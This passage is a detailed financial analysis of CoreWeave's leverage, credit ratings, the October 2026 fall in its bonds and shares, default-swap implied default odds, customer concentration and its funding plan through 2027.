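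S&P and Moody's each make their own adjustments to leverage, but both generally count lease obligations as debt and add rent back to earnings, which would give CoreWeave a higher ratio than debt alone. S&P's standard table puts a company with debt above 5 times EBITDA in the weakest of six categories, "highly leveraged". CoreWeave was above that level in June with or without leases. The agencies also consider the strength of the business and where earnings are heading, so leverage of 6.3 times doesn't determine a rating by itself. They usually set a level of leverage at which they would consider a downgrade, but it's not clear how close CoreWeave is to any of those levels.

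Michael Levitt, a columnist for *Credit Strategist*, thinks all three ratings are too high. In an article dated 13 August, he argued for a rating of B− or CCC+, two or three steps below S&P's, until CoreWeave proves it can make a profit and reduce its debt. On S&P's scale, a company rated CCC+ depends on favorable conditions to meet its obligations.

Levitt bases his case on the balance sheet. He put CoreWeave's debt and leases at more than eight times its shareholders' equity, and the June figures support him. Long-term debt and operating leases were $43.3 billion and equity was $5.0 billion, a ratio of 8.6 before counting anything due within a year. He also pointed out that the company's short-term obligations exceeded its short-term assets by more than $10 billion. The gap was $11.4 billion, but $2.7 billion of those obligations was deferred revenue, which CoreWeave settles by providing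 computing power instead of cash.

He estimated that CoreWeave would have to generate or raise at least $10 billion a year to meet its financing obligations, before operating costs and new equipment. That estimate now looks low. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the principal due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion in June to $11.0 billion by the end of September. Interest at the rate forecast for the fourth quarter would add about $4.4 billion. The total, roughly $15 billion, is more than a year's EBITDA at the fourth quarter's likely level. EBITDA should keep growing in 2027 as unfinished data centers open, but CoreWeave will probably still need to raise new money to repay some of its existing debt.

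Most of Levitt's argument would apply to any company building this fast with borrowed money, which weakens it. CoreWeave's book equity is small partly because the company records depreciation and interest now for contracted revenue that is due later. If the customers pay, a B+ rating could prove harsh. A CCC+ rating also seems hard to reconcile with the fact that CoreWeave could still borrow at investment-grade rates against Meta's contracts in December, though those lenders were relying mainly on Meta and the chips.

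Levitt's advice looks better now that CoreWeave's share price has fallen. He said the company should sell as many shares as possible while the price was high, and use the money to reduce its reliance on expensive loans. Instead, CoreWeave added to its debt in September by selling $4.2 billion of convertible notes. In late October, the distressed-debt investor George Schultze told Burns that the company would need equity, and called it "'Exhibit One' for overleveraged balance sheets". Raising $5 billion would have taken about 48 million new shares at the price of around $105 when Levitt's warning was reported. At mid-November's price of about $53, it would have taken about 94 million, or 17% of the existing shares.

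## How CoreWeave's bonds and shares fell

CoreWeave's shares peaked at about $184 in June 2025 and had lost more than half their value by 9 October 2026, when they closed at $82.08. A week later, after the worst week of that month, they were at $61.39. Press reports put the total fall from the peak at more than 60%, and about five sixths of it had happened by 9 October.

The shares recovered from about $79 in early March 2026 to about $128 by early May, then fell 52% by 16 October.

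| Date | Share price | Below June 2025 peak | Below early May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May 2026 | about $128 | 30% | – |
| Late July | $65–69 | about 64% | about 48% |
| 9 October | $82.08 | 55% | 36% |
| 16 October | $61.39 | 67% | 52% |
| 5 November | about $46 | 75% | 64% |
| 13 November | $53.13 | 71% | 58% |
| Low in the week to 20 November | about $40 | 78% | 69% |
| 4 December | about $48 | 74% | 63% |
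| 7 December | about $45 | 75% | 65% |

CoreWeave's shares were nearly as low in late July as in mid-October, but the company still raised a $2.6 billion loan in August and sold $4.2 billion of convertible notes in September. The bigger change in October was in the bonds.

### The week of 14 October

According to Burns, worries about the economy and about how much companies were spending on AI set off a worldwide selloff in AI-related securities that began on 7 October. Phillips and Peck (2026) reported in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that the main index of chipmakers' shares then fell for six trading days in a row. CoreWeave's shares lost about 5% over Monday 12 and Tuesday 13 October, then fell 15.46% on Wednesday 14 October, to about $66.

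Phillips and Peck struggled to identify what set off Wednesday's selling. That morning the government published higher inflation figures than investors expected, and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds briefly passed 5.30%. Higher Treasury yields push down the price of nearly all bonds, but they can't fully explain the selling, because Treasury yields fell back by the end of the day as nervous investors moved into government debt, while CoreWeave's bonds and shares stayed down.

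CoreWeave's debt better explains the drop in its shares. Investors had started selling its bonds on Tuesday, a day before the big drop in the shares, and by Wednesday some of the bonds yielded more than 15%. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart of the yield on X, and Edwards links the post to the fall in the shares. The post may have drawn more attention to the bonds, but they were already falling.

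McBee's interview about borrowing from insurance companies came out at the same time. According to *“股债双杀”的CoreWeave* (鲍, 2026), investors took it as a sign that CoreWeave planned to borrow much more, which added to the selling.

On Thursday the yield on the 9.75% notes due in 2031 rose above 16%, according to the Reuters story *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Elon Musk commented "yikes" on social media. The shares still recovered 5.9% that day, to $69.69. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had expressed confidence in CoreWeave, and Deutsche Bank's analysts called the selloff a buying opportunity. Intrator had told his staff in a memo on Wednesday that there would be times when "the market misunderstands and acts irrationally".

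The recovery lasted one day. On Friday the shares fell 11.91%, ending the week 25% down.

### Whether news of the founders' sales caused the fall

The $3.3 billion total came out on Friday 16 October, according to Ehsan. The shares fell $20.69 that week, but $12.39 of that drop had happened by Thursday's close, so the news could have caused at most Friday's $8.30 fall.

It probably explains little of that either. CoreWeave and Nebius, a rival neocloud, were the two worst performers in the Nasdaq-100 index on Friday, and a report about CoreWeave's founders is not much of a reason to sell Nebius. (This isn't conclusive, because investors could have sold Nebius simply because CoreWeave was falling.)

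The bonds are a cleaner test of the report's effect, and their price shows no sign that it alarmed bondholders. The 9.75% notes already yielded over 16% on Thursday, before the report. They recovered on the Monday after it, and when they reached a new low on Tuesday 20 October, the yield was again about 16%.

Ehsan argues instead that regular selling by the founders adds shares to a market already short of buyers. That could have weighed on the price over the past year, since 32 million shares is nearly 6% of the company. But it doesn't explain the October fall well, because the founders' disclosed plans had ended or were nearly used up by then, though they may have had newer ones.

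The fall in CoreWeave's share price more likely drew attention to the stock sales than resulted from reports of them. Bloomberg had already published a $2.3 billion count of the sales in June, and the October update got more attention because investors who had just lost a quarter of their money in a week wanted to know who had sold.

### What a price of 79 cents means

On 20 October the 9.75% notes fell to 79.25 cents on the dollar, according to Burns. They had been above 83 the day before, after Goldman Sachs upgraded the shares and argued that investors were overestimating CoreWeave's future borrowing costs.

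At a price of 79.25, a buyer pays $79.25 per $100 of face value and receives $9.75 a year in interest, or 12.3% of the purchase price. The buyer also gains $20.75 when CoreWeave repays the full $100 in 2031. Spread over five years, that gain raises the yield to about 16%.

Investors usually call a bond distressed when it yields at least ten percentage points more than a Treasury bond of similar maturity. Treasury yields were around 5%, so the threshold was about 15%, and CoreWeave's notes yielded more than that. Some investors instead use a price below 80 cents on the dollar, and the notes were below that too. The term means that buyers are pricing in a serious chance of default. It doesn't require a missed payment, and CoreWeave hadn't missed one.

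CoreWeave's contract-backed loans kept their value much better, as expected of loans with a claim on chips and customer payments. The table gives Burns's prices for 20 to 22 October.

| Debt | Price per $100 | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| 9.625% senior unsecured notes | $77.50 | down $3.25 in a day |
| 9.75% senior unsecured notes | $79.25 | down about $4 in a day |
| DDTL 5.5 (shorter contracts) | $97.75–98.75 | down about $3 since 1 October |
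| DDTL 4.0 (Meta contracts) | $98.50–99.50 | down about $1 since early October |
| DDTL 5.0 (two customers' contracts) | $99.00–99.50 | slipped below $100 the week before |

Judging by the prices, investors seem to have feared that the parent company could run out of money while most of the deals beneath it kept working. The loans would have fallen much further if investors had thought that CoreWeave's customers were about to stop paying. DDTL 5.5, whose contracts end before the loan does, fell the most of the three loans.

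### How default swaps turn into a probability

Much of that week's coverage put CoreWeave's chance of defaulting within five years at more than 60%. The figure comes from credit default swaps (CDS), contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. A swap's price, called the spread, is a yearly premium in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Reuters put CoreWeave's spread at around 1,000 basis points on Thursday morning. Reuters' private-credit report of 16 October, quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), put that week's high at about 1,200.

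Take a spread of 1,117 basis points, which is inside that range. Insuring $100 of debt then costs $11.17 a year. If CoreWeave defaults, its bonds will still be worth something, and by convention traders assume 40 cents on the dollar. The seller of the swap would therefore pay out $60. To break even on average, the seller needs the yearly default rate to be about $11.17 divided by $60, or 18.6%:

annual default rate ≈ spread ÷ (1 − recovery rate) = 0.1117 ÷ 0.60 = 0.186

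At that rate, CoreWeave's chance of surviving five years is e^(−0.186 × 5), or 39%, so its chance of defaulting is about 61%. Reuters reported nearly 63%. Assuming a 40% recovery, the Reuters figure fits a spread of almost 1,200 basis points better than the rounded 1,000 in the same article. Reuters also reported a default chance of about 30% for a year earlier, which would correspond to a spread of around 430 basis points.

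The answer depends a lot on the assumed recovery.

| Spread | 20% recovery | 40% recovery | 60% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 basis points | 46% | 57% | 71% |
| 1,117 basis points | 50% | 61% | 75% |
| 1,200 basis points | 53% | 63% | 78% |

A lower assumed recovery implies a lower chance of default because the swap premium is fixed. If each default costs the seller more, fewer defaults are enough to use up the premium. CoreWeave's noteholders could easily get back less than 40 cents on the dollar, since the subsidiaries' lenders have first claim on many of its chips and contracts. With a 20% recovery, the same swap price implies a default probability of about 50%.

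Even with the right recovery rate, the calculation usually overstates the probability of default. Companies tend to default in bad times, when sellers of default insurance are also losing money elsewhere, so sellers charge more than their expected losses. Buyers may also accept a high price because they already hold CoreWeave's debt and need protection quickly. If the true five-year probability were 40%, the break-even premium would be about 613 basis points, and a seller who received 1,117 would keep the other 504 as payment for taking the risk.

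Past default rates also suggest caution about the 61% figure. Over the long run, about one in six companies that S&P rated B defaulted within five years, as did nearly half of those it rated CCC or lower. S&P rated CoreWeave B+ in August. That rating may have been too generous, but taken literally, a 61% probability of default would make CoreWeave a worse risk than the average company in the CCC group, only a month after it raised $4.2 billion. The rise in the spread over the year is better evidence than the percentage because it shows that investors became much more worried, whatever the true probability was.

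### Other neoclouds and their lenders

The new lows of 20 October followed a fall of more than 32% in the shares of Elice Group, often called South Korea's CoreWeave, on their first day of trading. Investors had ordered almost 400 times as many shares as Elice was selling, according to Burns, but Elice had set its price on 6 October, the day before the selloff began. Firmus, an Australian neocloud backed by Nvidia, started marketing a listing the same day and shelved it within three days because investors weren't interested.

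On 19 October Microsoft canceled a deal for a data center in Britain, which cast doubt on plans by Nscale, another neocloud, to go public. A portfolio manager told Burns that a few weeks earlier such "small, overseas events wouldn't have meant much".

Companies still borrowing had to pay more. On 15 October, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to improve the terms for lenders on a $5 billion loan they were arranging for Volta Infrastructure Holdings, an AI cloud startup. The final yield was above 11%, which, 鲍 reports, matched the highest rate yet in AI infrastructure financing. The average junk bond yielded 8.41% that Wednesday, an 18-month high.

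Bonds that finance data-center buildings also fell. Bonds from Tract Capital Management, Prime Data Centers and Cipher Digital all reached their lowest prices since they were issued, and the average price of junk-rated data-center bonds fell from about $101 to about $95. CoreWeave isn't necessarily a tenant of any of these three companies, so investors seem to have been marking down the whole industry.

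Other developers depend on CoreWeave directly. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, reported that Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds in June 2026 to finance a data center for CoreWeave. The interest rate was 7%, down from 10% the previous November. The title is a little misleading because Applied Digital is the borrower. But CoreWeave's rent is supposed to repay the bonds, so their buyers were taking a risk on CoreWeave too. If CoreWeave stopped paying, Applied Digital would need a new tenant for a building full of specialized power and cooling equipment, quite possibly when other neoclouds were also in trouble.

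Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies in place of banks, have a similar problem. The investment firm Carlyle estimates that such funds could finance about $1 trillion of AI infrastructure, and advised lenders to limit the share of their money that goes into this industry before construction speeds up. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, told Reuters that investors were still comfortable financing projects further from completion, but were "demanding more compensation for it".

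Some of the pressure came from the amount of debt that companies were expected to issue. American companies had sold $106 billion of bonds for project financing by mid-October, nearly three times the total for all of 2025, much of it for data centers. Goldman Sachs expected more than $300 billion worldwide in 2027. John Yovanovic of MetLife's investment arm told reporters that the problem was the supply still to come over the next year and a half, not any change in borrowers' credit over the past year. Lenders who expect many similar bonds have good reason to wait for a better price, even if they think CoreWeave will repay its debt.

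### From the bonds to the shareholders

Falling bond prices hurt shareholders most directly by making new borrowing more expensive. The $2.75 billion of 9.75% notes cost CoreWeave $268 million a year in interest. Selling the same amount at 16% would cost $440 million a year, and the extra $172 million would reduce what is left for shareholders.

CoreWeave has avoided paying that so far. When it published its third-quarter results on 10 November, Agrawal, the chief financial officer, said the company did not intend to sell more unsecured debt at the parent company at current yields (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). It would borrow against particular customer contracts instead. But the parent still has to pay its share of the equipment's cost, and unsecured notes used to be a main source of that money. Without them, it needs customers to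 pay in advance or investors to buy new shares.

CoreWeave's shares rose more than 5% in late trading after it reported its results and raised its revenue forecast above what analysts expected. On the morning of 12 November, the shares were down 16.8% at $50.75, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Trading Snapshot Shows 16.8% Stock Loss at $50.75* (2026). If that is right, they had closed at about $61 the day before and lost much of the gain within a day. They ended that week at $53.13. The following week they dropped 24%, to roughly the $40 listing price, according to the German market report *CoreWeave-Aktie nach -24%* (2026).

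By 3 December the shares had recovered to around $54, but they fell about 12% the next day. On Monday 7 December CoreWeave announced that Jane Street, a trading firm and CoreWeave customer, would invest another $3 billion. Jane Street agreed to pay $60 each for 7 million shares and 43 million pre-funded warrants (Stanciuc, 2026, *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027*). The holder of a pre-funded warrant pays almost the full share price upfront and can get the share later by paying the tiny remainder. The shares had closed at about $48 on Friday, so $60 looks like a 25% premium.

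But Jane Street also gets 50 million ordinary warrants, each letting it buy a share for $95. *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) valued the warrants at $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion. Subtracting that from the $3 billion leaves $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion for 50 million shares, or $28 to $42 each. On those estimates, Jane Street bought at a discount of 12% to 42%.

The shares closed 5.65% lower that day, as 金融界's *前一笔投资已亏56%，华尔街量化巨头为何再砸30亿美元押注CoreWeave？* (2026) reported, even though CoreWeave said it had raised all the money it needed at the parent-company level to serve its existing contracts through 2027. Shareholders had reason to be unhappy about the price, because at the $109 a share that Jane Street paid in April, CoreWeave could have raised the same $3 billion with about 28 million shares instead of 50 million.

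CoreWeave also sold about $650 million of stock on the open market during the quarter, which at $50 a share would be another 13 million shares. That brings the total to about 63 million new shares, roughly twice as many as the three founders have sold since the listing. Unlike the founders' sales, the new shares reduce every existing holder's percentage stake in the company. If the share price passes $95, Jane Street can buy another 50 million shares.

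Bondholders are better off after a deal like this. CoreWeave receives nearly $3 billion that it never has to repay, and Jane Street, as a shareholder, ranks behind bondholders if the company fails.

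## Whether customer contracts can carry the debt

CoreWeave's backlog rose from about $104 billion at the end of June 2026 to $132.5 billion at the end of September, nearly three times its debt. If customers pay the full backlog, CoreWeave can probably repay what it owed in September. But it can't collect the full amount without building much more capacity, and it needs new money to do that.

### What the backlog counts

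Nearly all of June's backlog, about $103.7 billion, was remaining performance obligations, according to Edwards. These are services a company has agreed to provide under contracts the customer can't cancel. The rest was CoreWeave's estimate of further revenue from committed customers. CoreWeave notes in its second-quarter results that both parts depend on it delivering the service and keeping it available. Unless a customer has agreed to pay in advance, it owes nothing for chips in an unfinished data center.

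Most of the third-quarter increase in CoreWeave's backlog was already public in August, when the company disclosed more than $25 billion of new commitments signed too late for the June figure. The backlog grew by $28.5 billion over the quarter, even after CoreWeave earned $3.66 billion of revenue from it. New contracts therefore came to about $32 billion, of which at most about $7 billion was first disclosed in November.

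About 41% of CoreWeave's performance obligations as of June, or $42.5 billion, falls due through 2028. The figure fits the company's revenue forecasts better if the period ends in mid-2028 rather than December. At the second quarter's adjusted EBITDA margin of 59%, that revenue would leave about $25 billion before interest. CoreWeave has $11.0 billion of principal due in 2027 alone, and its interest is rising toward more than $4 billion a year, so the $25 billion won't also pay for much new equipment.

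Much of CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog comes from contracts that haven't started. The company expects its revenue to reach an annual rate of $20–21 billion by the end of 2026. At that rate, it would need about six and a half years to work through the backlog, but its long contracts last only four or five years.

### The case for repayment

Evan Schlossman is a principal at Neostellar Capital, a listed venture fund that owns CoreWeave shares. He told Edwards that CoreWeave could repay its debt because it has take-or-pay contracts with "extremely high-credit-worthy customers". He argued that Microsoft has few ways out of its contracts other than bankruptcy, which is very unlikely.

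Schlossman has a financial interest in being right, though a smaller one than before. Neostellar bought $25 million of CoreWeave stock in 2024 and sold 40% of it in 2025 for a gain of $15 million. The proceeds would have covered its original investment.

The figures partly support him. If CoreWeave earned a 60% adjusted EBITDA margin on the whole September backlog, it would have about $80 billion before interest, tax and equipment. Repaying the $46.9 billion of debt would leave $33 billion. Roughly $11 billion of that would go to interest if CoreWeave repaid the debt evenly over five years at 7.9%, the average rate management gave in November.

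The remaining $22 billion would have to cover tax, head-office stock pay and the equipment CoreWeave still needs to buy for those contracts. In September it had 4.6 gigawatts of power under contract but only 1.7 gigawatts running, according to Global Data Center Hub. Some of the equipment for the rest is already on the balance sheet as construction in progress, but $22 billion is well below what CoreWeave spends in a year. The contracts could plausibly repay today's debt, but the margin for error is much smaller than the gap between $132.5 billion and $46.9 billion.

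### A few large customers

CoreWeave's top three customers supplied 72% of revenue in the second quarter. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that the largest customer supplied 30% of revenue in the third quarter. The company's filing identifies that customer only by a letter.

That customer paid for about $1.1 billion of service in the quarter. Without that revenue, and with costs unchanged, CoreWeave's adjusted EBITDA would have been about $1.15 billion instead of an estimated $2.25 billion. After $846 million of interest, about $300 million would have remained. In the same quarter, CoreWeave repaid $1.06 billion of principal on its three oldest contract-backed loans alone.

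This danger depends on the customer. Microsoft and Meta can pay for computing with profits from their other businesses. AI developers such as OpenAI have relied heavily on investors' money, so their ability to honor a five-year contract depends partly on whether investors keep funding them.

Lenders on one of CoreWeave's older loans, DDTL 2.1, advance 90% of equipment costs for one class of customer contract and 75% for another, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The two classes reportedly correspond to Microsoft and OpenAI.

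A take-or-pay clause doesn't help much if the customer has run out of cash. CoreWeave would have a legal claim on the customer and chips it could rent to someone else. But if OpenAI couldn't raise money, other AI developers would probably be struggling too, and CoreWeave would be looking for new customers just as demand was falling. Customer defaults and lower rents for its chips would therefore tend to happen together, and Schlossman's point about Microsoft doesn't address this.

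Jane Street is a milder case of the same overlap between customer and investor. It signed a $6 billion contract with CoreWeave in April and has since agreed to invest a total of $4 billion in CoreWeave's stock. The contract is probably sound, because Jane Street is a profitable trading firm that needs the computing power for its own business. But CoreWeave now depends on Jane Street for both revenue and capital.

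### Late data centers and ways out of a contract

CoreWeave says 98% of its revenue comes from committed take-or-pay contracts, but customers owe that money only for capacity CoreWeave has made available. If the capacity is late, the customer may be able to end the contract.

The contracts CoreWeave has filed with regulators give customers several ways to cancel. One is a force majeure clause, which covers delays caused by events outside anyone's control, such as a natural disaster. OpenAI can cancel an order if such a delay lasts 30 days and get back any prepaid money that CoreWeave hasn't yet earned, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Meta's agreement also provides for refunds after a delay, but CoreWeave has redacted how long the delay must last. Thirty days is a very short time in data-center construction, although a delay caused by a slow contractor might not count as force majeure.

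Oracle used a clause of this kind on 24 September, when it sent a force majeure notice to the developer of a data center in New Mexico, seeking to defer its payments if the site misses its 2028 opening. Oracle said such notices "do not, by themselves, establish a project delay". Lenders were still worried enough that $18 billion of loans connected to the site traded at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Schlossman named an event like this as one of the few ways Microsoft could get out of its CoreWeave contracts.

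CoreWeave could be late bringing its contracted power online for many reasons. In the third quarter it added more than 900 megawatts of contracted power but only about 200 megawatts of running power. At that rate, it would take about three and a half years to switch on the power it has already contracted. It will presumably speed up, but it doesn't control grid connections or permits, and more than 1.3 gigawatts of its contracted power is outside the United States, including in India and Indonesia.

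In four of the newer loans, a breach by CoreWeave that lets the customer terminate the contract also stops surplus cash from reaching the parent company.

CoreWeave says it is complying with its loan conditions, and it hasn't disclosed any customer terminations or refunds. But in the third quarter it moved $1.9 billion of customer prepayments out of deferred revenue "as contracts became cancellable", after a similar move of $1.3 billion in the first quarter. A customer that can cancel may be able to get its unused money back, so CoreWeave could no longer treat that cash simply as payment for future service. The change shows that "noncancellable" contracts can become cancellable, though it doesn't mean that the customers want to leave. The $1.9 billion is nearly as much as the $1.98 billion of operating cash flow that CoreWeave generated that quarter.

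### What older chips will earn

When a contract ends, CoreWeave has to renew it or find another customer, and some loans will still be outstanding. Critics expect older chips to rent for much less by then, though their rental prices have risen so far.

CoreWeave's management said in November that prices had risen about 25% across its products in July and another 10% later in the quarter. Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper chips rented for 30% to 50% more than in the second quarter. Ampere dates from 2020, so the higher rents are good evidence for CoreWeave's accounting assumption that six-year-old chips can still earn money.

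CoreWeave also charges much more for shorter contracts, at more than $40 million a year per megawatt compared with $20–25 million for contracts of four or five years. At those prices, a three-year contract would bring in more than $120 million per megawatt and a five-year contract at most $125 million. If the three-year contracts behind DDTL 5.5 are priced like other short contracts, CoreWeave needs much less revenue in the two years that the loan continues after they end.

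But today's high prices are weak evidence of prices in 2029. Global Data Center Hub attributes part of the price increase to scarcity, which will end when supply catches up. CoreWeave and its rivals are all borrowing to add supply, and Nvidia keeps releasing more efficient chips. CoreWeave's building leases run 12 to 15 years, so it will have to fill the buildings through several generations of chips.

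### Why CoreWeave needs new money even if everyone pays

CoreWeave raised its forecasts for 2026 with its third-quarter results. The August figures come from Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog* (2026) and Wheatley.

| 2026 | August forecast | November forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $12.4–13.2 billion | $13.0–13.3 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | $0.96–1.15 billion | $1.275–1.375 billion |
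| Capital spending | $35–39 billion | $37–39 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate at year-end | $18.5–19.5 billion | $20–21 billion |
| Running power at year-end | over 1.85 gigawatts | over 1.85 gigawatts |

The last row didn't change, so CoreWeave expects more revenue from the same amount of power. That's good for profit, but it makes the forecast depend more on prices staying high.

CoreWeave's capital spending this year is almost three times its revenue. Its adjusted EBITDA should be about $8 billion and its interest about $3.1 billion. Even if every customer pays on time, CoreWeave will have about $5 billion to put toward $38 billion of equipment and buildings. It has to get the other $33 billion from lenders, suppliers, shareholders and customers who pay early, and it also has to repay old loans.

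The gap comes mostly from timing. In the hypothetical deal from the section on borrowing, $100 million of equipment brings in $28 million a year after running costs, so even a very profitable deal takes more than three years to earn back the cost of its equipment.

CoreWeave could shrink the gap by signing fewer contracts, but its cash outflow after capital spending has grown each quarter this year, from $4.7 billion to $5.7 billion and then $7.5 billion.

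One forecast puts CoreWeave's first adjusted profit in the first half of 2028. Adjusted profit subtracts interest but not stock-based pay. The company's guidance implies adjusted operating income of about $800 million in the fourth quarter of 2026, or about 16% of revenue, against roughly $1.1 billion of interest. At the revenue rate it expects by year-end, it would need a margin of around 22% to break even. That seems achievable by 2028, unless interest on new borrowing grows as quickly as income from new data centers. Even with an adjusted profit, CoreWeave would still need outside money if it were growing quickly.

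### The funding plan of 10 November

On the day of its results, CoreWeave said it expects to cover the "significant majority" of its construction costs through 2027 with customer prepayments, credit from hardware suppliers, its own cash flow and loans backed by customer contracts. Agrawal, the chief financial officer, projected less than $5 billion of new debt at the parent company through 2027, as Dina reported, and no new unsecured parent debt at current yields.

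The table compares the plan with how CoreWeave funded itself in the first nine months of 2026, using Cape Fear Advisors' figures.

| Source of money | January to September 2026 | Plan through 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract-backed loans, after repayments | $8.0 billion | 70–100% of each deal's capital spending |
| Senior and convertible notes | $14.5 billion | No unsecured notes at current yields |
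| Supplier credit and other debt | $3.4 billion | More supplier credit; under $5 billion of parent-level debt |
| Customer prepayments | $3.5 billion | About $9 billion within three months |
| Private sales of new shares | $3.0 billion | – |

CoreWeave is giving up its largest source of money and relying on customers to replace much of it. This is plausible because customers have paid something in advance on 70% of its deals this year, and some have paid for the whole contract. When chips are scarce, a customer with spare cash has good reason to pay early for a place in the queue. Prepayments also cost CoreWeave much less than borrowing at 7.9%, unless it has offered big discounts to get them.

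However, an early payment brings forward money that CoreWeave would otherwise receive later. More than $3 billion of the $9 billion relates to infrastructure that is already running, so those customers will pay less in future. Where the loan terms are public, lenders value a contract after deducting what the customer has already paid, so a prepayment can reduce how much CoreWeave can borrow against it.

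Supplier credit has a different drawback, which is that the parent has to repay it. If Agrawal's $5 billion limit excludes this kind of credit, the parent's obligations could grow by much more than $5 billion.

The words "at current yields" also leave CoreWeave free to sell unsecured notes again if investors become less worried.

### What had arrived by 7 December

On 7 December, CoreWeave announced more than $9.5 billion in funding and said it had now met the parent company's funding needs for its existing backlog through 2027. The total includes $3 billion from Jane Street, about $650 million from shares sold on the market, the $4.35 billion loan backed by Meta's contract and a prepayment of more than $1.5 billion from a new customer.

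Not all of this money had reached CoreWeave. It had agreed the price of the Meta-backed loan but was still completing the paperwork, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and part of the loan will sit in escrow, an account that CoreWeave can't yet draw on freely. CoreWeave also hadn't received the $1.5 billion prepayment it expects. With the $9 billion from November, it expects more than $10.5 billion from customers, according to TMTPost's *CoreWeave称已落实2027年底前积压订单所需融资* (2026). It didn't say how much of the $9 billion had come in, and the three months don't end until February.

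A rough check suggests that the claim is plausible. If CoreWeave spends $38 billion again in 2027 and contract-backed loans cover 80% of it, the parent needs $7.6 billion for the rest. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of the principal due in 2027 is outside those loans, which adds $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion. The parent therefore needs about $12 billion to $14 billion, plus interest on its notes. The share sales and prepayments come to about $14 billion, and the parent also receives surplus cash from existing deals. That's enough if the prepayments arrive, but a shortfall of several billion dollars would force CoreWeave to raise more money from investors.

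CoreWeave's claim covers only contracts it has already signed. It said any further fundraising by the parent in 2027 would mainly support growth. CoreWeave added about $32 billion of contracts in one quarter, so it will probably want to keep growing.

McBee wants to borrow from insurance companies, which fits the contract-backed part of the plan. Insurers collect premiums years before they pay claims, so they need long-term investments, and regulators generally make them hold more capital against risky bonds. They are therefore natural buyers of an investment-grade loan that Meta's payments will service, but much less suited to the parent's junk-rated notes. This means insurers' money won't easily pay for the part of each deal that the parent has to fund.

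### Three views of CoreWeave's prospects

When Goldman Sachs upgraded the shares in October, its analysts argued that investors were underestimating the returns from CoreWeave's computing equipment and overestimating its borrowing costs, according to Burns.

Both arguments have held up fairly well as statements about the business, though CoreWeave's shares were lower in early December than when Goldman upgraded them. CoreWeave agreed to pay about 7% on its December loan when its unsecured notes were yielding far more, but it got that rate by borrowing on Meta's credit. The price increases it reported in November imply better returns on its chips.

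The distressed-debt investor George Schultze expected CoreWeave to run out of options in the debt markets. He reasoned that lenders who see a company's existing bonds yielding 15% become reluctant to keep "funding business plans forever", so shareholders have to provide the money. Less than seven weeks later, CoreWeave had arranged to raise $3.65 billion by selling shares and warrants. He was right about equity but too pessimistic about debt, since lenders offered at least $8 billion for the Meta-backed loan.

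Luke Yang, the Morningstar analyst, told Burns that CoreWeave had borrowed so much because debt used to be cheaper than equity in the long run. With yields this high, he considers new shares or convertible notes the natural choice. That makes sense for the company and needn't be a sign of desperation, but it is still expensive for shareholders who have to sell part of the business at a low price.

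Gartner forecasts that 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030 because their revenue won't cover their costs. That reasoning applies to CoreWeave in 2026, when its adjusted operating income will cover less than half of its interest. But CoreWeave is larger than most neoclouds and has more signed contracts, so it is more likely than average to be among the 20% that stay independent.

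CoreWeave could also lose its independence without defaulting. If a richer company bought it, the buyer would normally take over or repay the debt, and lenders might do very well. The founders would have to agree to the sale, because they control most of the votes.

### What a delay, a lower price or a higher rate would do

The same invented deal shows which problems cost the parent most. The parent puts in $20 million, and a subsidiary borrows $80 million at 8%, repaid over five years. The customer pays $36 million a year and running costs are $8 million. The table shows how much cash the parent gets back, before its own interest and overheads. A negative number means the parent had to put in more money.

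| Case | By the end of year 5 | After five years of service |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | $40 million | $40 million |
| Service starts a year late | $9 million | $37 million |
| Rent is 25% lower in the last two years | $22 million | $22 million |
| Interest is 11% instead of 8% | $32 million | $32 million |
| All three together | –$9 million | $10 million |

In the late case, the parent pays $6.4 million of interest during the idle year, and the subsidiary then has to repay the loan in four years instead of five. If the customer waits and still pays for five full years, as the table assumes, the delay costs the parent only $3 million in the end, but the parent gets most of its money a year after the loan is due. If the customer refused to extend the contract and nobody else rented the chips, the parent would get back $9 million of its $20 million.

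The lower rent does more lasting damage. The parent recovers its $20 million only if the price falls by about 28% or less in the last two years. If the price halved, it would get back about $4 million.

A three-percentage-point rise in the interest rate costs $8 million, less than the fall in rent does. A single deal can therefore withstand expensive borrowing fairly well if the chips start on time and keep earning. If all three things go wrong, the parent loses half its investment even though the first customer pays every bill. By the end of the fifth year, the parent has also had to provide another $9 million to keep the subsidiary from defaulting on its loan.
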